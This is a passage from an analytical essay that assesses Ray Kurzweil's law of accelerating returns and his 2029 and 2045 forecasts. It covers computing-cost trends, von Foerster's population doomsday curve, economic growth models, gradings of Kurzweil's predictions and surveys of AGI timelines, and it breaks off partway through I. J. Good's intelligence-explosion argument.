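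Jonathan Huebner, another physicist, counted more than 7,000 innovations in a reference history of science and technology and divided the counts by world population. He reported in 2005 that the rate per person had peaked in 1873 and had since fallen to about its level in 1600. Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary and could not measure innovation. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to his own milestones. The total rate of innovation could also have risen while the rate per person fell, because the population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005.

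Even a good count of inventions would leave out how much each one matters. The economist Barkley Rosser argued in a reader's comment at Econlib (2005) that the number of innovations could double without doubling productivity growth, if research brings diminishing returns.

### Computing power per dollar

Kurzweil has much better evidence for computing, where there is something definite to measure. He plotted the calculations per second that $1,000 bought on 49 well-known machines from across the twentieth century. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

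The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a plateau, and that a new one takes over as the old one levels off. He sees Moore's law as the latest part of a longer trend, and he expected the law to end by 2019 but the growth to continue.

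William Nordhaus, a Nobel-winning economist, published his own record of computing performance in 2007. He also found that performance had improved greatly over manual calculation, by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion. But he saw one major break in the trend around the Second World War, when electronic machines arrived. A slow exponential followed by a faster one looks much like Kurzweil's accelerating curve, but it gives no reason to expect further acceleration.

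Kurzweil's claim that a new technology takes over when an old one reaches its limits has a similar weakness, since four such replacements within one industry don't establish a law. In aviation, jets took over from propellers and the supersonic Concorde followed, but Concorde retired in 2003, and airliners now fly at about the speed they did in the 1960s.

Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepts that physics must eventually stop the growth of computing but says the limit is very far off. He calculates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, roughly 10²⁶ times his estimate for a human brain. This answers the claim that computing is about to reach a physical limit, but it doesn't show that engineers will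 reach that limit or how long they will take. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, objects that Kurzweil treats the trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, and he does write that people can "confidently predict its continuation".

### An equation that never reaches infinity

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book, expresses the law in equations, where *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. These assumptions give d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, where *k* is a constant, so knowledge grows exponentially.

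His price data curve upward more steeply than that, so he offers two ways to strengthen the model. One lets spending on computing grow exponentially as well. The other adds a network effect. Kurzweil reasons that each user of a network gains a benefit proportional to the logarithm of its size, so a network of *n* users is worth about *n* log *n*. By analogy he writes:

d*W*/d*t* = *W* + *W* ln *W*

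Here ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing both sides by *W* gives a growth rate of 1 + ln *W*, which rises as knowledge accumulates. The logarithm of *W* then grows roughly exponentially, and *W* itself grows double-exponentially. One way to picture this is that the number of digits in *W* keeps doubling. A ten-digit number becomes a twenty-digit number, then a forty-digit number, and remains finite however long the process continues. (The solution printed in the appendix, *W* = exp(e*ᵗ*), fits the equation without its first term, but the slip doesn't change the kind of growth.)

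Both versions produce double-exponential growth, but the acceleration is self-sustaining only in the version with the network effect. In the other, it comes from an outside input, rising spending. It isn't possible to tell from a curve of computer prices which of the two is at work.

Kurzweil also considered d*W*/d*t* = *W*², which sends knowledge to infinity at a definite date. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the slower equation matched his data. Robert Metcalfe, who invented Ethernet, proposed that a network's value grows as *n*². Putting his rule into the slower equation changes the network effect only slightly but produces a finite-time singularity.

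Hans Moravec had explored this boundary in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and found that the singularity appears somewhere between computing power proportional to *W* and to *W*². In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows how sharp the boundary is. He confirms that if AI capability, *A*, grows at the rate *A* log *A*, its growth is double-exponential and never reaches infinity. But if the logarithm is raised to any power above 1, even 1.001, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, and no data on computing could distinguish 1 from 1.001.

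Kurzweil has kept to a finite version of the Singularity. His *Epilogue* (2005) puts the whole universe's computing capacity at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend the change. Because his Singularity is not a point where an equation breaks down, he has to choose its date in some other way.

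### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

The calculation starts with the brain's computing power. Moravec had estimated that matching the image processing in a small part of the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that part, which implies roughly 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Simulations of hearing and of the cerebellum gave 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵. Kurzweil settled on 10¹⁶ to be cautious, though he allowed that copying a particular person's mind might require 10¹⁹. The agreement between the three estimates is less reassuring than it looks, because each scales up a sensory or motor region and assumes that the parts of the brain used for reasoning need a similar amount of computation for their size.

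Kurzweil expected an ordinary $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He thought specialised chips and idle machines on the Internet would bring that forward to around 2020. He expected the software to take about another decade, so he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, conversing indistinguishably from a person.

To date the Singularity, Kurzweil multiplied computing power per dollar by the world's yearly spending on computation, which he expected to reach $10¹² by 2030, equivalent to a billion purchases of $1,000 each. At 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain, ten billion human brains have a combined capacity of 10²⁶ calculations per second.

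| Kurzweil's figures | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second bought by $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Purchases of $1,000 a year | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New machine capacity each year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | equal | a billion times greater |

The multiplication is correct, but the inputs don't agree with the rest of the book. Elsewhere in the same chapter, $1,000 of computing matches a thousand brains by 2030. That is 10¹⁹, a hundred times the figure in the table. The formula in the appendix doesn't reach 10²⁶ until about 2049, and for 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly a fortieth of that. Getting from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years would require a doubling every five months.

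Kurzweil would probably not be troubled by a factor of forty. He argues that underestimating the brain by a factor of a thousand would delay the Singularity by only about eight years, and that even a factor of a billion would delay it by about 21. These delays are short because he assumes that computing power per dollar will double about every ten months or faster.

The billionfold threshold is harder to defend. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument, questions why machines equal to all human brains would not already cause profound disruption. It also points out that Kurzweil counts the hardware made in a year, although he wants to compare total capacities. The difference is small if machines last only a few years. The jacket copy for Kurzweil's 2024 sequel says that by 2045 people will enhance their intelligence "a millionfold" by connecting their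 brains to AI. This is a different quantity from the billionfold of 2005, though both are predicted for 2045.

Kurzweil reaches 2045 by comparing machine capacity with human capacity, and his calculation includes no measurement of AI improving AI. He does describe such a loop in a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, where machines with access to their own design improve it in an "increasingly rapid redesign cycle". He had already noted in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that computers worked out many details of their successors' design. If the redesign cycle were as powerful as he expects, a trend produced mainly by human engineers would be a poor guide to when it happens. But it is unclear why 10³⁵ calculations per second should bring about a Singularity at all if the cycle were weak.

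### The curve and today's hardware

In January 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card with a list price of $1,999. It performs about 105 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, or about 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. Kurzweil expected 10¹⁶ per $1,000 for that year, nearly 200 times as many.

The size of the shortfall depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the same card when it uses four-bit numbers, which are very imprecise but good enough for many AI programs. By that measure, the card falls short by a factor of six. This reading of the forecast is reasonable because Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that his projections assumed the simple calculations used in neural networks. Adjusting for inflation since 2005 narrows both gaps by more than a third.

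The rate of growth is a bigger problem for Kurzweil than the level. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in computing, estimated in 2023 that the performance per dollar of graphics processors doubled about every two and a half years, or every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. Under Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time is less than eleven months by 2025. Switching to less precise numbers has brought large extra gains, but engineers are already down to four bits and can't keep halving that for long.

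At one doubling every 2.1 years, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2100 on the generous count, and about a decade later on the strict one. Heavier spending could bring the billionfold total forward, but spending ten times as much would save only about seven years. At this slower rate, a thousandfold error in the estimate for the brain would shift the date by 21 years, compared with the eight Kurzweil allowed.

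His idea that new technologies take over from old ones has done somewhat better. When single processors stopped getting much faster in the 2000s, manufacturers combined many simple ones in parallel, and performance per dollar kept rising. He had expected three-dimensional molecular circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over during the 2010s. They have not, and growth continued at a slower rate than he had observed.

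### Brains, software and the rest of the economy

Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing data with insight. Biologists can now read genomes very quickly, but their understanding of genetics has grown much more slowly.

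Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft who funded a large brain research institute, developed this objection with the computer scientist Mark Greaves in a 2011 article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". They described a "complexity brake", in which each further step in understanding a natural system such as the brain takes more work because scientists uncover more special cases as they learn. They added that the law of accelerating returns is not a law of physics and could stop holding.

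Kurzweil replied the same month, arguing that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen supposed because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes, much less than many computer programs. He also cited a planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of 43,000.

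The genome argument is weak, because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and a brain also takes years of experience to develop. The algorithm example is better, but it concerns a precisely defined mathematical task, whereas Allen was talking about software that nobody knew how to specify. AI developers later trained large neural networks on text and images without first working out how the brain functions, so slow progress in neuroscience held AI back less than Allen expected, and brain scanning contributed less than Kurzweil hoped.

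The Australian economist John Quiggin raised a different problem in a 2005 review of the book, which he republished in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He argued that technical change outside computing had slowed to a crawl. His printed copy took six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as his great-grandfather's books would have taken, though in that time he could have downloaded whole shelves of text for a few cents. He also wrote that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that biotechnology had recently produced nothing to match penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

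According to Quiggin, believers reply that future technology will make such limits irrelevant, since people who can upload their minds won't need faster cars. That reply assumes the Singularity in order to defend it. Recent vaccines and obesity drugs have weakened his medical example, but he identified a real gap in the evidence. Kurzweil says the law covers all technology, but his most precise measurements come from information technology. Testing whether the whole economy accelerates requires economy-wide data.

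### The population curve that ended in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years. In most animal populations, crowding eventually slows growth. The three researchers proposed that humans are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming nature and grows faster.

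They assumed a growth rate that rises with the size of the population, and the data gave a rate almost exactly proportional to it. That is enough for a finite-time singularity. With *t* as the year, the fitted formula was:

population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. The curve differed from historical population estimates by only about 7% on average, and the researchers gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way. They calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within thirty years. They wrote that food would not run out, because technology had always kept up, but that people's great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite.

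| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

For three decades the formula seemed very accurate. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections. In 1987 Umpleby, who followed the debate for years, published an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

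The formula's failure was visible in the growth rate more than a decade before it was visible in the total population. According to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen places the peak in the growth rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of von Foerster's article. By 1987 the formula required growth of 2.5% a year, and the population was growing at about 1.8%. The total remained above the curve only because of its earlier lead, which lasted until about 1993.

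People began having fewer children. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that better medicine, hygiene and food production had let more children survive, and that parents then chose smaller families, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended cutting the birth rate roughly in half, though they thought this would take deliberate population control.

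The precise date was also less certain than its margin of error of five and a half years suggested, because that margin covered only errors that could arise if the formula was right. A physics blog post, *End of the world in 2026?*, shows that a slightly different exponent and a doomsday around 2100 also give a reasonably good fit.

### Growth models for the whole economy

The economist Michael Kremer explained the same pattern more fully in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. For most of history, better technology meant more food and therefore more people, who had still more ideas. This makes the growth rate proportional to the population, as Ord notes, and leads to a singularity if nothing interrupts the loop.

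Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on the shape of one curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age separated several populations for about ten thousand years. By the time European ships reconnected them, technology was most advanced in Eurasia and Africa, where most people lived. The Americas came next, then Australia, and then Tasmania, which had only a few thousand inhabitants. The theory predicts that order, although these places differ in many ways besides population. His model also allowed for people having fewer children once they became rich, which breaks the loop. AI could restore it if more income again produced more researchers, this time as software.

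Robin Hanson read the long record as a series of steps. In his account, the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, about every 900 years under farming, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. If another transition brings a similar jump, the economy would double at least every three months and possibly every week. Hanson's steps and a smooth hyperbola like von Foerster's both match the past fairly well, but they imply different futures, because steps allow long periods of steady growth and don't require growth to become infinite. Hanson has only two earlier transitions to estimate the size of a third, though, and they don't show when it will come.

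In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a model to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. He included random shocks so that he could say how surprising any departure from the curve would be. His median date for infinite output was 2047. But growth over the past few decades was slower than the model predicted, which is also how von Foerster's curve began to fail. Roodman did not expect infinite output. He took the result as a sign that the economy is unstable over long periods, and he showed that output can collapse as well as explode in a model that includes natural resources.

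The closeness of Roodman's 2047 to Kurzweil's 2045 is probably a coincidence, because Roodman's date marks infinite output, while Kurzweil's marks a billionfold ratio on a curve that never becomes infinite. The early figures are also partly guesswork. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued in 2020 that estimates for ancient times are too unreliable to distinguish steady acceleration from one large jump around the Industrial Revolution.

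Even without a mechanism, a fitted curve can show that growth has accelerated before, which is a good reason not to assume that today's growth rates are permanent. Ord argues that a hyperbola can be a useful model for a limited period if it fits better than equally simple curves, even though something must stop the growth before infinity. The curve can't show when it will stop applying. To judge that, someone has to know what produces the growth and check whether that cause is still operating.

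In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", first circulated in 2015, Nordhaus asked what should happen if ever-cheaper computing were about to accelerate the whole economy. The answer depends on how easily information can replace other things. If it replaces them easily, spending shifts towards computing, and computing's rapid growth raises the growth of everything else. If people still want houses, meals and nursing care, those slower industries take a growing share of spending and hold down average growth.

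Nordhaus's seven tests used economic data, mostly from the United States, on measures such as productivity growth and the share of income going to owners of capital. Five pointed away from a singularity. Productivity growth, for example, was not accelerating. The share of income going to capital was rising, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that the two favourable tests put any singularity around the end of this century or later. His data predate the large language models that now do some office work and programming, so the results describe an economy in which computers had replaced relatively little human thinking. Economists can repeat the tests with new data, and a sustained rise in productivity growth together with a rapid shift of income towards capital would be evidence that the economy was now heading towards a singularity.

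## Kurzweil's predictions scored, and what experts expect

Kurzweil has published many predictions that can be checked against events. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009, 2019 and 2029, including computers, schools and warfare. The first two of those years have passed, and graders' estimates of his accuracy range from 7% to 94%.

Kurzweil gave his own predictions the highest grades. In January 2010 he told a blogger that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right or nearly right. In a longer review that October, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 127 of 147 predictions as successes, the source of the often-quoted 86% figure.

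Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, recruited volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. He published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), and in 2020 he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019. A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, graded the 2009 list separately. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published the lowest grade, working from a list on Wikipedia.

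| Grader | Year predicted | Items | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | True, or likely within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | True, or likely within a couple of years | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
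| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | True or weakly true in 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | Various | Wikipedia's list | True as written | 7% |

### Why the 2009 grades differ

Kurzweil marked 115 of his 147 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the prediction to come true within the next year or two. He argued that he had made his predictions by decade, and that his critics had said he was wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years.

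He defended his forecast for supercomputers in the same way. He had predicted a machine capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and IBM planned to switch one on in 2012. The fastest machine in late 2010 was only about an eighth as powerful, a gap that would take three years to close if performance doubled every year.

Lateness explains little of the gap between 86% and 42%, though, because Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years as well. The bigger difference is how generously the graders read the predictions. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players clipped to sleeves and a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets, although a gadget carried in a pocket is not embedded in the jacket.

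Before reading Kurzweil's review, Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. In *Kurzweil's predictions*, he reports that Kurzweil interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour in the review.

For the larger exercise, Armstrong split the text into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list in random order. The nine volunteers made 531 judgements on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. About 46% of the judgements were "false" or "weakly false". *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* includes his instructions. He told volunteers to ask whether somebody in 1999 could have used the prediction to make a profit. They were not to give vague wording the benefit of the doubt, but they were also not to mark a prediction down for being obvious, so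 "computers will get faster" would have counted as a success.

The Youtopia volunteers had nearly the same instructions but could choose which statements to grade. The lower score they gave is less reliable because they may have picked the statements that annoyed them.

Even with strict rules, the percentage of correct predictions depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one out of two. A grader who treated the passage as a single prediction about intelligent roads would give him zero out of one. Many of the statements also depend on the same trend in computing, so the 172 statements provide much less evidence than 172 independent ones would.

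Luu objects to counting "weakly true" as a success. Without that category, the volunteers' 42% falls to about 27%. His own 7% comes from the Wikipedia list as it stood when Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis cited it in an article repeating the 86% claim. That list differs from Kurzweil's 147 predictions, so the gap between 7% and 86% doesn't show how much the two men disagree about the same predictions.

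Luu is more useful on how Kurzweil goes wrong. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu points out that the actual annual gain was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, much of it from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. He started with an inflated growth rate and assumed it would accelerate, which makes almost any threshold seem close.

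### Elastic wording and the three-dimensional chip

In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, criticized the predictions without scoring them, arguing that many have so many loopholes that they can hardly fail. For example, Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010, becoming small enough to fit into clothing and the surroundings. This was false if taken literally, but if it meant only that phones and other small devices would do much of a computer's work, it was already true in 2005.

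Rennie also found that Kurzweil had made two different predictions about the same cancer drugs. In the main text of the 1999 book, Kurzweil says only that they will help to reduce cancer. In an imaginary conversation elsewhere in the book, a woman from the future tells him that this was an understatement and that such treatments have ended most cancers as major killers. He replies that he hadn't been willing to predict that. He could point to one passage or the other whatever happened to the drugs.

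Rennie was less impressed than others by even Kurzweil's best-known success, his 1990 prediction that portable computers would connect people to worldwide information services. In 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers through a national network called Minitel. This doesn't make the prediction wrong, but a forecast that other well-informed people were also making is weak evidence for a special law of technological change.

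Kurzweil and Rennie gave opposite grades to the prediction that "three-dimensional chips are commonly used", though they knew roughly the same facts. Ordinary chips have their circuits on one flat layer, while three-dimensional chips stack several layers. Kurzweil scored the prediction as true because manufacturers were already stacking layers in most image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors. Rennie called it simply wrong because stacked chips were still a niche product. He cited a market forecast that, even by 2015, they would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. Kurzweil's review cites a similar forecast of 6% by 2015.

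They disagree over the word "commonly", and Armstrong's test of profit is a reasonable way to settle it. A chip designer who read the sentence in 1999 would probably have expected stacked processors and memory to be normal products by 2009, and would have lost money preparing for them. Manufacturers adopted stacked memory on a large scale during the following decade, so Kurzweil was right about the direction but too early.

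### The 2019 predictions did worse

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 had twice as long to come true, and also twice as long to go wrong. Armstrong's 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements of them. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown: 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. (Rounding takes the total to 101%.)

Five predictions, all about virtual reality or simulated touch, received only "false" grades from the volunteers. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images, and another was that people would be unable to tell whether a visitor was physically present. The predictions with the best grades were that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would still be a political problem despite very strong encryption. Some passages were barely gradable. In response to the call for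 volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, one reader quoted a sentence about employees' "own learning and skill acquisition" and asked what Kurzweil was talking about.

A few predictions came true soon afterwards for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil's theory. He had expected most teaching and meetings to be remote. This was false in 2019, but the pandemic made it true for much of 2020.

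His record also varies by subject. A reader who had graded earlier predictions thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but did much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps became as useful as he had expected, though several years late, and neural networks are now widely used. His economic forecasts were less accurate. The New Atlantis singled out his prediction of "continued economic expansion" for a year when the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s. Alex Knapp, who graded the 2009 predictions for Forbes, also found most of them wrong.

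If Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 are all about ten years late, most of them should be true by 2029. If technology moves at half the speed he expected, they should be true by 2039. The gap is wider for his longer forecasts, since one made in 1999 for 2029 would come true in 2039 on the first view and in 2059 on the second. The gradings aren't yet enough to tell these possibilities apart, and a mixture of accurate, late and mistaken predictions seems more likely than either.

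It is also hard to say what a good score would be, because nobody knows how many of these statements an ordinary well-informed person would have got right in 1999. Luu reports that the economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 public bets, mostly by betting against dramatic events that others had predicted. Caplan's method is excellent for winning bets, but nobody using it in 1999 would have predicted smartphones. Armstrong thought 42%, or even 30%, was respectable for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, and that the worst part of Kurzweil's record was his own assessment of it.

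### The prediction for 2029

Kurzweil's most important open prediction is human-level AI by 2029. He has repeated this date for more than 25 years, but his definition of human-level AI has changed. Originally, a computer had to pass the Turing test. In a June 2024 interview with *The Observer*, he said that human-level intelligence generally means matching the most skilled humans in a particular field, and that AI would do this in most respects by 2029. He allowed a few more years for things like Oscar-winning screenplays and deep philosophical insights. He also expected artificial general intelligence, which he defined as doing everything any human can do but better, at about the same time.

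Matching the best people in nearly every field is much harder than passing for an ordinary person in conversation. If a computer passes the Turing test in 2029 but is still a mediocre scientist, Kurzweil's older prediction will be right and the newer one wrong.

The older version has unusually clear terms because Kurzweil bet on it. In 2002 he and Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Kapor bet that none would, arguing that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not acquire by reading.

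Their rules call for three judges, three human participants and one computer. Each judge interviews each of the four candidates by text for two hours, then decides which are human and ranks all four from least to most human. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human and do at least as well in the rankings as two of the three people.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, describes the best-known modern Turing test experiment. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the person. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like a young person familiar with internet culture, judges chose it 73% of the time, significantly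 more often than they chose the person. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56%.

This was a real pass of a short Turing test, but it didn't meet the terms of the bet. Kapor's judges get 24 times as long with each candidate, which is enough time to ask about the candidate's childhood and ask again an hour later to see whether the story has changed.

The experiment also raises doubts about what passing would mean. Without instructions to play a character, the same GPT-4.5 model scored only 36%. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly rephrases people's statements as questions, scored 23%, slightly more than the far more capable GPT-4o, which also had no character to play. The test measures how well a machine imitates casual human conversation, which is only loosely related to how well it can do difficult intellectual work.

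Kurzweil has considered narrowly losing the bet. In a film he made, an AI called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would win the money but asks whose vision of the future would then have been correct. That is a fair question about general outlook. But the law of accelerating returns is supposed to make dates predictable, so a four-year miss would matter more for Kurzweil than for someone who had only said that machines would pass eventually.

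If a machine instead passed the full test in 2027, Kurzweil would deserve considerable credit, because he published his date when Kapor and many others thought it absurdly early. His case for 2045 would gain much less, because that date depends on a hardware trend that is already well behind his forecast, and passing the test would not put it back on schedule. A pass in 2027 would show that human-like conversation needed less progress in cheap hardware than he thought, or that companies had made up the difference by spending more.

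An early success on the harder version of the prediction would matter more. AI that could match the best human researchers might speed up its own development and produce superintelligence well before 2045, or it might run into problems that get harder faster than it improves. In either case, a date calculated from hardware would have little to do with the outcome.

### What experts and forecasters expect

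Kurzweil's forecast is still earlier than those of most experts. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. It published the results that June in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute asked when most of the panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, an AI must be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

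The median expert thought there was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. People often leave out that assumption when they quote the dates. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40%, half of 80%.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed a broader sample of AI researchers in late 2023. It received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, about 15% of those it contacted. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to take over every occupation completely, and their combined answers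 gave a 50% chance by 2116.

These two answers are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupations would be left. Perhaps people think of nurses, judges and priests when they read "occupation", and of something a computer might do on a screen when they read "task". The date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted only a year before. Forecasts that depend so heavily on wording and the year's news are not precise, though the shift does show that researchers were changing their minds quickly.

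Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions and have them scored, are much earlier. In July 2026, the forecast dates were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker standard combines a Turing test with a reading-comprehension test, a mathematics exam and an old video game. The stronger one includes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, and assembling a model car from its instructions.

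| Forecasters | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Better than top professionals, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, 2026 | Better than top professionals, if before 2100 | 2050 |
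| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2116 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. A machine could pass all the Metaculus tests and still be worse than a good lawyer at practising law. But people also choose whether to join Metaculus, and those who expect AI to arrive soon are probably more likely to join. Kurzweil's date of 2029 is close to the forecasts of this enthusiastic online community and about two decades earlier than the forecast of the institute's panel.

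### What a forecasting record can and can't show

A good forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that of the things she considers 70% likely, about 70% happen. Checking this requires many predictions with stated probabilities and clear outcomes. Kurzweil gave very few probabilities, so graders can count his correct predictions but can't tell whether he was well calibrated.

The panellists give probabilities, and some of their questions have already been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent results on AI benchmarks suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to move the panel's dates somewhat earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier, because a system can exceed expectations on a test long before it outperforms a good professional at every part of a job.

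A record on short-range forecasts is also an uncertain guide to accuracy on long-range ones. Luu quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy on political and economic forecasts fell towards chance at about five years out. Some technological trends are easier to predict than revolutions or elections, but 2047 is more than twenty years away, and nobody has a scored record on many AI forecasts that far ahead.

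Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced to a spreadsheet mistake the earlier finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who had published that finding in 2012, both agreed. The correction removes one reason to ignore experts, but it doesn't show that their predicted dates are accurate.

Surveys are better evidence of what informed people believe, including about an intelligence explosion. In its 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked about a version of the argument in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. About 54% of the researchers who answered gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct, compared with 51% in 2016. The question didn't cover how quickly they expected improvements to get harder to find, or whether they thought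 a shortage of computing power would slow the loop down, so two researchers could give the same answer while disagreeing about both.

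## Arguments from first principles for and against an intelligence explosion

AI systems have never fully taken over AI research, so trend lines and surveys can't show what would happen if they did. Philosophers, economists and AI theorists have instead tried to work it out from general assumptions about intelligence, design and trade.

### Good's argument in five steps

Written out in full, Good's argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* has five steps:

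1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
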